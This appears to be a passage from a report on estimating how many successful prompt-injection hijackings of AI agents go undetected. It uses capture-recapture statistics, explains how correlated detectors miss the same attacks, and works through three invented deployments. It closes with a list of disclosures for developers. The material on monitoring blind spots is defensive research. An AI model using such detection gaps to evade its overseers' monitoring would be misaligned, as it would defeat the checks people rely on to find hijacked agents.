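When two detectors each find some of the successful attacks, researchers can estimate the total number of successful attacks from the overlap between the findings. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population when they can't catch every animal.

Let N be the unknown total. One detector finds n₁ attacks, the other finds n₂, and m attacks appear on both lists. The detector that found n₁ caught a share n₁/N of all attacks. If the detectors work independently and every attack is equally easy to find, it should also have caught about that share of the other detector's n₂ attacks. So n₁/N ≈ m/n₂, which rearranges to

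N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) gives this derivation and mentions that programmers have used the method to estimate the number of faults in software.

Suppose two programs search an agent's logs for successful hijackings. One finds 40, the other finds 30, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 6 = 200. Together the programs have found 64 different attacks, so about 136 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. Five shared attacks would have given 240, and seven would have given 171.

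The estimate is much too low when both detectors miss the same kinds of attack. Suppose that besides those 200 hijackings there were 800 more with wording that neither detector could recognise. The detectors would still find 40 and 30 hijackings, with six found by both, and the formula would still give 200. The developer would think it had found 32% of all hijackings when it had found 6.4%. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) points out that cases no source catches are never observable, and that independence between sources is often doubtful.

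Detectors that look at the same kind of evidence often miss the same attacks. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) used three methods to find phishing emails sent from employees' accounts. Two of them compared the text of messages, and both missed newly worded attacks that the main method caught. Partial dependence can also skew estimates based on overlap. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) describes how researchers in 1998 used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web. The engines tended to find the same pages, and a later analysis that allowed for some pages being easier to find gave a figure about 2.5 times as high.

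The estimated total can also be too high. If an email filter deletes every attack it catches, those attacks never reach a second detector further along, so the overlap between the two is too small.

For example, in the study by Elzer and colleagues, two simple decoys recorded 1,799 addresses and two more elaborate ones recorded 1,859. Together they recorded 2,793 different addresses, so 865 appeared in both groups. The formula gives a total of about 3,870 addresses, including roughly 1,070 that no decoy recorded. The true number is probably higher, because large scanners tend to visit every machine they can find, which inflates the overlap. One attacker may also use many addresses, so this isn't an estimate of the number of attackers.

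Capture–recapture can't estimate the number of successful attacks when none have been observed, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A developer can instead apply it to failed attempts to estimate how many attacks its agents faced. But the developer would still have to check separately whether successful attacks are harder to spot than failed ones.

### Three quiet years

Each of these three invented deployments has gone a year without a known incident. Suppose an observer is initially undecided between the fragile and robust agents of the earlier calculations, which have attack success rates of 5% and 0.1%. After a clean record, the odds favour the robust agent by a factor of e^(0.049nd). Here n is the number of *different* attacks, so that copies aren't counted as independent evidence, and d is the chance that at least one copy of a successful attack is discovered.

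| Deployment | Different attacks (n) | Chance of noticing a success (d) | Ratio in favour of robustness | Confidence in robustness, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent, 500,000 users, full logging | 400 | 70% | 900,000 to 1, or 12 to 1 allowing for a blind spot | 92% with that allowance |
| Payment agent, 300 users | 5 | 80% | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| Email assistant, two million users, no transcripts kept | 500 | 1% | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

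The coding agent's figures would be nearly conclusive if the 70% were accurate. It may be too high, though, because it comes from test attacks that the developer planted itself, and the developer's search may miss kinds of attack it hasn't thought of. The table therefore includes a 10% chance that d is only 2%. An observer who started at 50% still ends up 92% confident, while one who started at 10%, having seen how often skilled testers succeed, ends up at 56%.

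More months without an observed exploit would do little to remove that remaining doubt about the coding agent. The most helpful step would be to have outsiders plant new kinds of attacks and report how many the log search finds. The developer should also check how sophisticated the 400 attacks were.

The payment agent's developer would probably notice a theft, but hardly anyone has attacked the agent. At this rate, reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 15 years without an incident. The most useful missing measurement is how often skilled people succeed when they attack the product with the safeguards customers use. Several hundred varied attempts would take weeks and be far more informative than another year without an incident.

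The email assistant has two million users and has faced the most attacks, yet its clean record provides about as little evidence of robustness as the payment agent's. Without transcripts, a victim would have to work out the cause alone. The developer most needs a better value of d, and it could get one without keeping everyone's mail. If each attack reaches 20 mailboxes, keeping transcripts for a random 10% of users, with their consent, would capture at least one copy of 88% of attacks. The developer could then search those transcripts whenever it learned of a new attack technique.

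### What a developer should publish

A developer that cites a clean record as evidence of robustness should publish at least the following:

1. What it counts as an incident, including whether it counts cases where the user approved the harmful action or where false information corrupted the result without giving the agent a new instruction.
2. The dates, model versions and safeguards that the record covers.
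3. How many agents were in use, what untrusted content they read, and what they could do without approval.
4. How many attempts it recorded, both in total and after grouping copies, and how many of them the agent ignored, a safeguard stopped, or succeeded. It should list texts that a filter removed before the agent read them separately.
5. What share of transcripts it kept, for how long, and when it last searched them for newly discovered attacks.
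6. What share of planted test attacks its monitoring found, and whether outsiders designed any of them.
7. How often adaptive attackers succeeded against the same model and safeguards, and how many tries they had.

Most of these are totals and percentages that would do little to help an attacker. Some developers, especially small ones, won't have all of them. A developer that keeps no transcripts can still truthfully report that it knows of no incidents, provided it adds that it had no way of finding most incidents.
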